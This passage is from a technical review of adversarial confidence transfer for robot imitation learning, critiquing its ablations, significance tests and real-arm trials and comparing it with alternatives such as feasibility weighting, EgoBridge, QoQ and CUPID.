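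It is also unclear which learner the unweighted baseline used on the arms. Cao states that the arm policies used behaviour cloning, but the table labels the baseline GAIL, and the appendix with the pseudocode mentions only "standard imitation learning". The comparison is sound if the baseline was unweighted behaviour cloning under the wrong name. If it was GAIL, its gap to the full method combines the effect of the confidence weights with the effect of a different learner, which makes the shares in the last two rows hard to interpret for the arms.

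### What the ablations can explain

Cao and colleagues rank the full method first on the simulated arm, followed by Ours-Confidence, Ours-Feature and GAIL, and take this order as evidence that each component helps. In OT, however, Ours-Feature, which matches single features, succeeded less often than GAIL, which uses no confidence (31.2% of attempts against 42.8%), and also had a lower return.

One would expect this if the encoder had matched some useful target pairs with bad source pairs, so that the learner gave those target pairs too little weight. The sample attempts that Cao and colleagues posted on the project page also hint that the two methods fail in different ways, although four videos are very little evidence. GAIL ran out of time from three of four starting positions, as most of its demonstrations had, while Ours-Feature missed the plate from three of the four. No demonstration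 in OT misses the plate, so the learner was probably blending incompatible movements.

It is also unclear which component produced the largest gain in the table, the rise in OT from 59.6% to 92.8%. By the definitions in the paper's main text, partial trajectories produced it. But the table's caption calls the ablations "Ours-Single" and "Ours w/o $L_{\text{con}}$", which the project page defines differently. There, the second ablation already has partial trajectories and lacks only the matching of confidence scores. If the row labelled Ours-Confidence is that version, the 33-point gain came from the confidence-level loss.

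With either component removed, the method no longer beats DCC in OT, in OSC or on Reacher. On Ant, only the Ours-Confidence ablation still beats DCC, by a small margin.

### The significance test in the hard setting

Cao and colleagues report that the method's lead over DCC is significant for OSC, with $p=0.006$ for success and $p=0.031$ for return. The figures in their table don't support this if each run counts as one measurement.

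Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain the usual test for comparing two learning algorithms. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error, which depends on the standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the number of runs $N$. For the success rates in OSC, this gives

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N+s_2^2/N}}=\frac{52.4-49.5}{\sqrt{7.9^2/10+15.2^2/10}}=\frac{2.9}{5.42}\approx0.54$$

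With ten runs per method, $t$ must exceed about 2.1 for a difference to be significant at the 5% level. A value of 0.54 corresponds to $p\approx0.6$, so two equally good methods would differ by at least this much more than half the time. For the returns, $t\approx0.42$. If the true difference is 2.9 points, a researcher would need about 270 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it.

If Cao and colleagues paired the runs, for example by giving both methods the same demonstrations in each run, that would remove some of the noise, but not enough to make the difference statistically significant. Even if the two sets of results were perfectly correlated, the differences within pairs would have a standard deviation of at least $15.2-7.9=7.3$, and $t$ would be at most 1.26.

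The result is closer to the reported value if every attempt counts as an independent sample. Ten runs of 500 attempts make 5,000 attempts per method, so the standard error of the difference would be only about 1 percentage point, giving $z\approx2.9$ and $p\approx0.004$. Other researchers pool results in this way. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023), for example, treats 100 episodes from each of ten policies as 1,000 samples.

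But pooling can show only that these ten policies did better than those ten. It can't show that the method would do better if someone trained it again, because 500 attempts by one policy are all affected by whatever luck that policy had in training. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, similarly warns that a test underestimates the uncertainty if it treats jobs within one continuous run as independent.

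Pooling can't explain all the reported values, however. For Ant, the same calculation with ten runs gives $t\approx3.8$ and a $p$-value below 0.002, which is stronger evidence than the reported $p=0.031$, and pooling would make it stronger still. So if the reported values contain errors, not all of them favour the method. For the success rate in OT, the calculation gives $t\approx14.6$, which roughly agrees with the reported $p=5.6\times10^{-12}$.

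The spread between runs is also oddly small. Ours-Confidence has a success rate of 59.6% in OT, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If each run used 500 fresh starting positions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, even with identical policies. Perhaps every run used the same starting positions, in which case we can infer little from the small spread about how the policies would do from other positions.

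The evidence for a lead over DCC is therefore strong in OT, good on Ant, and weak on Reacher and in OSC. Even a significant result from a few runs deserves some caution. Colas and colleagues give an example in which two equally good algorithms differ with $p=0.031$ when each has five runs.

### The real arm

On the physical arm, the full method was again second only to the oracle in return and success rate. Cao and colleagues report $p=0.0004$ for its lead over DCC in return and $p=0.0052$ for its lead in success rate. They show the scores only in bar charts, so readers cannot recalculate the p-values from printed means and standard deviations, as they can for the simulated arm.

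They also don't explain how they ran the trials. They report 500 attempts each for the real and simulated arms, and say that all results come from ten runs. If each run had 500 attempts, the six methods in the charts needed 30,000 attempts on the physical robot. At one minute each, including resetting the cube, this would take 500 hours. If 500 was the total for each method, the 3,000 attempts would take 50 hours, which is feasible but still far more than usual. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts typical robot evaluations at 10 to 60 trials, and *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) gives 10 or 50 as examples of feasible sample sizes.

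The conditions of the trials may matter more than their number. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then failed in all eight attempts from the same starting conditions after someone reorganised the laboratory. A researcher who tested one method before such a change and another after it would find a large and highly significant difference that had nothing to do with the methods. The paper therefore recommends alternating between policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. Cao and colleagues don't report whether they did this.

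The experiment on the real arm is valuable because its demonstrations came from people rather than partly trained policies. But it is a fairly easy test of transfer between different robot bodies, since the source is a simulation of the same seven-joint arm.

### Changing the mix of source demonstrations

In the robot arm experiments, the source and target demonstrations had the same mix of good and bad attempts. This suits a method that matches distributions, because a different mix could force it to match good attempts with bad ones. Cao and colleagues therefore ran another test on Reacher and Ant, changing the source mix but keeping the target demonstrations the same.

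| Ant, source mix | Ant, return | Reacher, source mix | Reacher, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-49-97-5-1 | 1525.03±176.91 | 1-5-94 | −36.69±5.65 |
| 48-73-73-5-1 | 1489.85±268.22 | 1-49-50 | −37.38±10.11 |
| 48-97-49-5-1 | 1436.78±176.91 | 1-94-5 | −37.96±6.61 |
| 72-73-49-5-1 | 1351.44±115.59 | 47-48-5 | −37.61±5.50 |
| 97-48-49-5-1 | 1345.96±299.08 | 94-1-5 | −39.49±2.56 |

According to the caption, the numbers run from the random policy to the optimal one, and according to the text, the mismatch with the target grows from top to bottom. Both statements fit the Ant column, but they can't both be right for Reacher, where the target has 94 random demonstrations and one optimal one. In the caption's order, the first Reacher row would have 94 optimal demonstrations, making it the worst match in the column rather than the best. The Reacher mixes are probably listed in reverse, from optimal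 to random.

On that reading, the return falls by 2.8 points as the share of optimal source demonstrations rises from 1% to 94%. It stays well above GAIL's −47.13, which is surprisingly good, because a perfect match to a source that is 94% optimal would give nearly every target demonstration a high confidence, much as GAIL weights them all equally. The fall is also no larger than the noise between experiments, since the first row has the same mix as the main experiment, which gave −39.53.

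The Ant test is easier than it looks because every row has five demonstrations from the 75% policy and one from the optimal policy, so only the proportions among the three worst policies change. The return still falls by about 12%, but it stays above the 1,219 that DCC reached with the original mix. Neither column shows what happens to Ant or an arm when the source has many more good demonstrations than the target.

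### The missing comparison with a few target labels

The experiments don't compare transfer with the obvious alternative, a method that uses a few labels on the target robot. CAIL, which Cao and Sadigh had both worked on, needed only two ranked demonstrations out of 200 to do well on its own version of Reacher. If ranking two target demonstrations gives a better policy than transfer from a fully labelled source robot, transfer is worth using only where even two rankings are hard to get.

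Quality labels for the real arm's demonstrations were not hard to get. Someone guided the arm into the books five times and placed the cube in the middle of the shelf five times, and must have known which recordings were which. Cao and colleagues withheld that information from their method, as a test of transfer requires, but they could have given it to CAIL and reported the result alongside the others.

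## When can transferred confidence mislead, and what are the alternatives?

Without labels for the target robot's demonstrations, users can't detect wrong confidence scores until a policy trained on them performs badly, so it is important to know in advance when the transfer is likely to go wrong.

### When the target robot cannot do what the source robot did

The only limitation Cao and colleagues name is that the two robots must be correspondent. They hope to weaken this requirement so that only the confidence values must correspond.

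An example from Cao's dissertation shows why this would help. A seven-joint arm can carry a book to the empty part of a shelf by going either over the books already there or around them. An arm with only three working joints moves in a single plane, so it can go over the books but not around them. If the seven-joint arm is the source, the target cannot reproduce some of its best behaviour. The target encoder still has to match the whole source distribution, so it must give some target pairs the features of the route around the books.

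A behaviour missing from the target data is harmless as long as behaviour of the same quality takes its place. Suppose that 40% of the source pairs go over the books, 40% go around and 20% collide. If 80% of the target pairs go over and 20% collide, the encoder can divide the successful target pairs between the two routes, and all of them get high scores. But if 40% go over and 60% collide, the encoder can match the source pairs that go around only with collisions, so two thirds of the collisions score as successes.

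However, a method with the weaker requirement that only confidence corresponds would probably need some target labels. The target data contain no confidence values, so a learner can match the robots only through their states, their actions and the order of events. If none of these has to correspond, the unlabelled data don't determine which score each target pair should get.

Cao's own answer to impossible motions is a feasibility score, which measures how closely the target robot can follow a demonstration. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to track the demonstrations, with a reward at each step equal to minus the distance between the robot's state and the demonstrated one. If $R(\xi)$ is the discounted total reward for demonstration $\xi$, and $C$ is the highest such total in the set, the score is

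$$w(\xi)=\exp\left(\frac{R(\xi)-C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. With $\sigma=2$, a demonstration that the robot can track only to a total distance of 5 scores about 0.14 if the best one has a total distance of 1. The scale is relative, so the best demonstration scores 1 even if the robot can follow none of them well.

In one test, the three-joint arm learned to shelve a book from five demonstrations of its own and 43 from the seven-joint arm. Feasibility weighting gave a higher return and success rate than unweighted GAIL, in simulation and on a real arm. A test on a simulated swimmer is more relevant to broken correspondence. The swimmer's back joint could bend by only 10 degrees, and most of its demonstrations came from swimmers with very different joint limits. The average return was 74.9 with feasibility weighting, 31.2 with GAIL, and 5.3 with DCC,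 which translates between robots. Cao explains that DCC distorted the demonstrations by forcing a match where none existed, although DCC also lacked the random source trajectories it normally trains on. Confidence transfer also forces a match, but this test did not include it.

Using feasibility scores to filter out source demonstrations that the target robot can't perform would add requirements to confidence transfer. The scores compare states directly, so both robots must describe their states in the same way. The tracking policy must also be trained on the target robot or a simulator of it. The scores also don't measure quality, so a collision that the target robot can reproduce perfectly gets a score of 1.

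### When the two sets differ in quality

Suppose that 80% of the source pairs are good but only 20% of the target pairs are. If the confidence distributions match perfectly, the scorer marks 80% of the target pairs as good, so at least 60% of all target pairs have the wrong score, regardless of how the encoder maps them.

Suppose pairs scored as good get weight 1 and pairs scored as bad get weight 0. In the best possible match, good behaviour gets 20 units of weight and bad behaviour gets 60. Bad behaviour then has 75% of the total weight, only slightly less than the 80% it would have without any scores. In the worst match, the scorer rejects exactly the good pairs, and the robot learns only from bad ones.

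Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for classifiers. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the shares of source and target examples that a classifier gets wrong. Let $d_Y$ be the distance between the two distributions of true labels and $d_Z$ the distance between the two distributions of features, both measured as Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. If $d_Y\ge d_Z$, then

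$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(d_Y-d_Z)^2$$

A perfect match makes $d_Z=0$. In the 80/20 example $d_Y^2\approx0.28$, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.14. Simple counting raises this minimum to 0.6, because a classifier that marks a share $q$ of both sets as good has error rates of at least $|0.8-q|$ and $|q-0.2|$. The theorem is still useful because it also covers imperfect matches. Zhao and colleagues show that using separate encoders for the two sets, as in confidence transfer, does not avoid the bound. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that the matching approach is "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

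Yet changing the mix of source demonstrations reduced performance only slightly in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. On Ant, the changes only made the source demonstrations worse than the target ones, which is safer than making them better. If 20% of the source pairs and 80% of the target pairs are good, a perfect match still gives 60% of the target pairs the wrong score. In the best case, though, these are all good pairs scored as bad, so every pair that keeps its weight is good.

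On Reacher, the policy did surprisingly well even with a source that was 94% optimal, probably because the source and target were far from perfectly aligned. Imperfect alignment can help. When Zhao and colleagues adapted classifiers between handwritten and photographed digits, accuracy on the target peaked within ten training iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. But someone without target labels can't see when accuracy peaks, and Cao's pseudocode trains until convergence. The Reacher result is therefore weak evidence that other tasks would tolerate such a mismatched source.

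If the target's share of good behaviour is known, a simple correction is to resample the source data to match it. In the 80/20 example, one could draw good source demonstrations a quarter as often and bad ones four times as often, so that the source also became 20% good. Counting the successes in 20 randomly chosen target demonstrations would estimate the target's share with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, without anyone having to score individual actions.

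### When good behaviour matches bad

Transfer can fail even when the source and target contain the same proportion of good data. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one-dimensional data. The source points lie evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are good. The target points lie evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are good. An encoder adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point. Both sets then lie evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can distinguish them, but the good source points are in the upper half and the good target points are in the lower half. A classifier that labels every encoded source point correctly therefore gets every encoded target point wrong. Before the encoding, the single rule "good if between −½ and 1½" classified both sets correctly.

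The lower bound is zero in this case because the label distributions are identical. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the target error is at most the sum of three terms: the source error, the distance between the two distributions, and the disagreement between the two labelling rules. Confidence transfer reduces the first two, but the third cannot be measured without target labels.

The same reversal can happen with robots. Cao describes two robots that each have two trajectories, $A$ and $B$, all of the same length. A translator that maps $A$ to $A$ and $B$ to $B$ satisfies DCC's consistency check, but one that swaps them may too. Partial trajectories don't remove this ambiguity from confidence transfer, because they fix only the order of steps within a trajectory. If $A$ is a success, $B$ is a collision and both are equally common, a flexible encoder can swap them without the discriminators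 detecting it, even when $K$ covers the whole demonstration.

A complete swap of good and bad demonstrations is harder when their proportions are unequal. In OT, the easier simulated-arm test, 10 of the 210 demonstrations on each robot were optimal. A swap would give high-confidence features to about 95% of the target data instead of 5%, which a discriminator could easily detect. Using the same mix on both robots therefore avoided a mismatch and also gave the method information about how many target demonstrations were good, though not which ones.

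Cao addresses swapped translations with weakly supervised correspondence learning. People compare the robots on one simple property, such as whether a four-legged and a five-legged ant are in the same place, which is much easier than deciding whether all their joint angles correspond. A neural network learns to predict these judgements, and training penalizes the translator when its output is not similar to its input. The method also checks the translated motion over several steps instead of one, because small errors accumulate.

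The two changes worked best together. When Cao translated a policy from a five-joint arm to a seven-joint arm, DCC had an average return of −255. Checking five steps alone raised this to −233, and comparing gripper positions alone raised it to −225. Using both raised it to −78, compared with −21 for the oracle.

Other tests used 1,000 comparisons of confidence between state-action pairs. With these, a two-legged walker with altered foot friction reached a return of 1,053, compared with 800 for the best version of DCC. The comparisons helped a one-legged hopper much less. But to judge whether two pairs have similar confidence, someone must already know how good the target pair is. Position comparisons could help the target encoder find the right match without anyone scoring the target demonstrations, so they would be a more natural addition to confidence transfer.

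A few quality labels would expose a complete reversal. One could pair five successful target demonstrations with five failures and check which of each pair gets the higher score. A reversed scorer would get all five pairs wrong, while a random scorer would have a 1-in-32 chance of getting all five right. The same labels could also help choose $K$ and $\lambda$ or decide when to stop training.

### Aligning humans and robots through their actions

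Learning from human recordings poses a similar matching problem. In *EgoBridge*, Punamiya, Patel and colleagues (2025) train one policy on robot demonstrations and on recordings from people wearing camera glasses. They argue that adversarial training and similar techniques, which match only the overall distributions of features, can discard the information a policy needs to choose its actions. Their method instead matches features and actions jointly.

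EgoBridge uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total distance moved, measured here as the squared distance between human and robot features. For each robot sample in a batch, the method finds the human sample with the most similar motion, allowing for differences in timing because people often work two or three times as fast as a teleoperated robot. It then multiplies the squared distance for that pair by a small number. If the human sample with similar motion is at a squared distance of 4 and an unrelated one is at 1, a multiplier of 0.1 reduces the 4 to 0.4, so the similar sample becomes the closer match. Training the encoder to reduce the total distance draws the features of such pairs together.

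Punamiya and colleagues report that EgoBridge achieved success rates up to 44 percentage points higher than earlier methods that also used human data, across three real manipulation tasks. The robot also learned some behaviour that appeared only in the human recordings. These results support matching by action, but they concern skill transfer rather than confidence transfer, because EgoBridge cannot separate good demonstrations from bad ones.

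Action matching also requires hand and gripper movements in a common format. The simulated arms of Cao and colleagues would meet this condition, because both used changes in gripper position as actions, but the four-legged and five-legged ants would not. Even on the arms, similar movements may differ in quality. For example, moving ten centimetres to the left is good if it brings the gripper to the plate but bad if it hits the wall. Action matching would therefore reduce the ambiguity in confidence transfer but not remove it.

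### Judging demonstrations on the target robot itself

Other recent methods avoid the matching problem by staying on one robot and using a little evidence about what works there. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, start with a few successful demonstrations, called the validation set. Their method, QoQ, uses influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example more weight would change a model's error on other examples. For each state-action pair, let $g(s,a)$ be the direction in which the policy's parameters should move to make the demonstrated action more likely, scaled to length 1. The score is

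$$\text{score}(s,a)=\max_{(s',a')\in\text{validation}} g(s',a')^\top g(s,a)$$

In the steering example from the beginning, suppose the policy drives straight on and a validation demonstration steers right. If the policy has only one adjustable parameter, a training pair that steers right pushes it the same way as the validation demonstration and scores 1, while a pair that steers left scores −1. Taking the maximum lets QoQ compare a grasp with other grasps and ignore the parts of the task where the arm is only approaching. QoQ then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the highest-scoring demonstrations. CAIL adjusts its weights through a similar comparison of gradients, but uses rankings in place of the validation set.

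A real arm trained on demonstrations that QoQ selected using ten successful validation demonstrations grasped a banana in 86.7% of its attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method. In a simulated task with equal numbers of successes and failures, 99.4% of the state-action pairs that QoQ kept came from successes. These results depend partly on extra information, because Lee and colleagues kept as many demonstrations as there were successes in the training set. They keep half when they don't know that number.

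In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead use the outcomes of the policy's trials. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it, and score each trial +1 for success or −1 for failure. Influence functions then estimate how much each demonstration made the actions in each trial more likely. The researchers multiply this influence by the trial's score and average over the trials to estimate whether the demonstration helps or harms the policy.

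In an experiment by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of its demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on demonstrations that CUPID selected using those failures succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. DemInf, which needs no labels and favours demonstrations whose actions are varied but predictable from the state, rated the less regular pick-ups lower, so the robot kept sliding the bin. Transferred confidence could fail in the same way, because if sliding worked on the source robot, it would get a high score.

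CUPID also raises doubts about whether quality is the right target. On standard simulated tasks, DemInf selected the demonstrations that people had rated highest, but policies trained on CUPID's selection performed as well or better. A version of CUPID that adds a quality measure beat selection by the true quality labels in three of five cases. A learner might therefore be able to do better than the oracle in Cao and colleagues' experiments, which weights demonstrations by their true confidence.

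| Method | Evidence from the target robot | Data from another robot | Successful demonstrations in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence transfer | None | Scored demonstrations | 5% in OT, 43% on the real arm |
| QoQ | Usually 10 or 20 successful demonstrations | None | 50–67% where the set included failures |
| CUPID | Outcomes of 25 real or 100 simulated trials | None | All, with varying skill |

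The newer methods need little evidence, but their tests did not include demonstration sets made up almost entirely of failures. If QoQ kept half of the 210 demonstrations in OT, at least 95 of the 105 it kept would be failures, because only ten of the 210 succeeded. CUPID can learn from failed trials alone, but in the bin experiment a third of the demonstrations already showed the strategy that worked. Confidence transfer may still have an advantage where good demonstrations are very rare and nobody can identify even a few of them.

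No independent replication or test of adversarial confidence transfer seems to have appeared by December 2026. Cao's dissertation repeats the original paper's results, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Agia and colleagues include the method in their comparisons.
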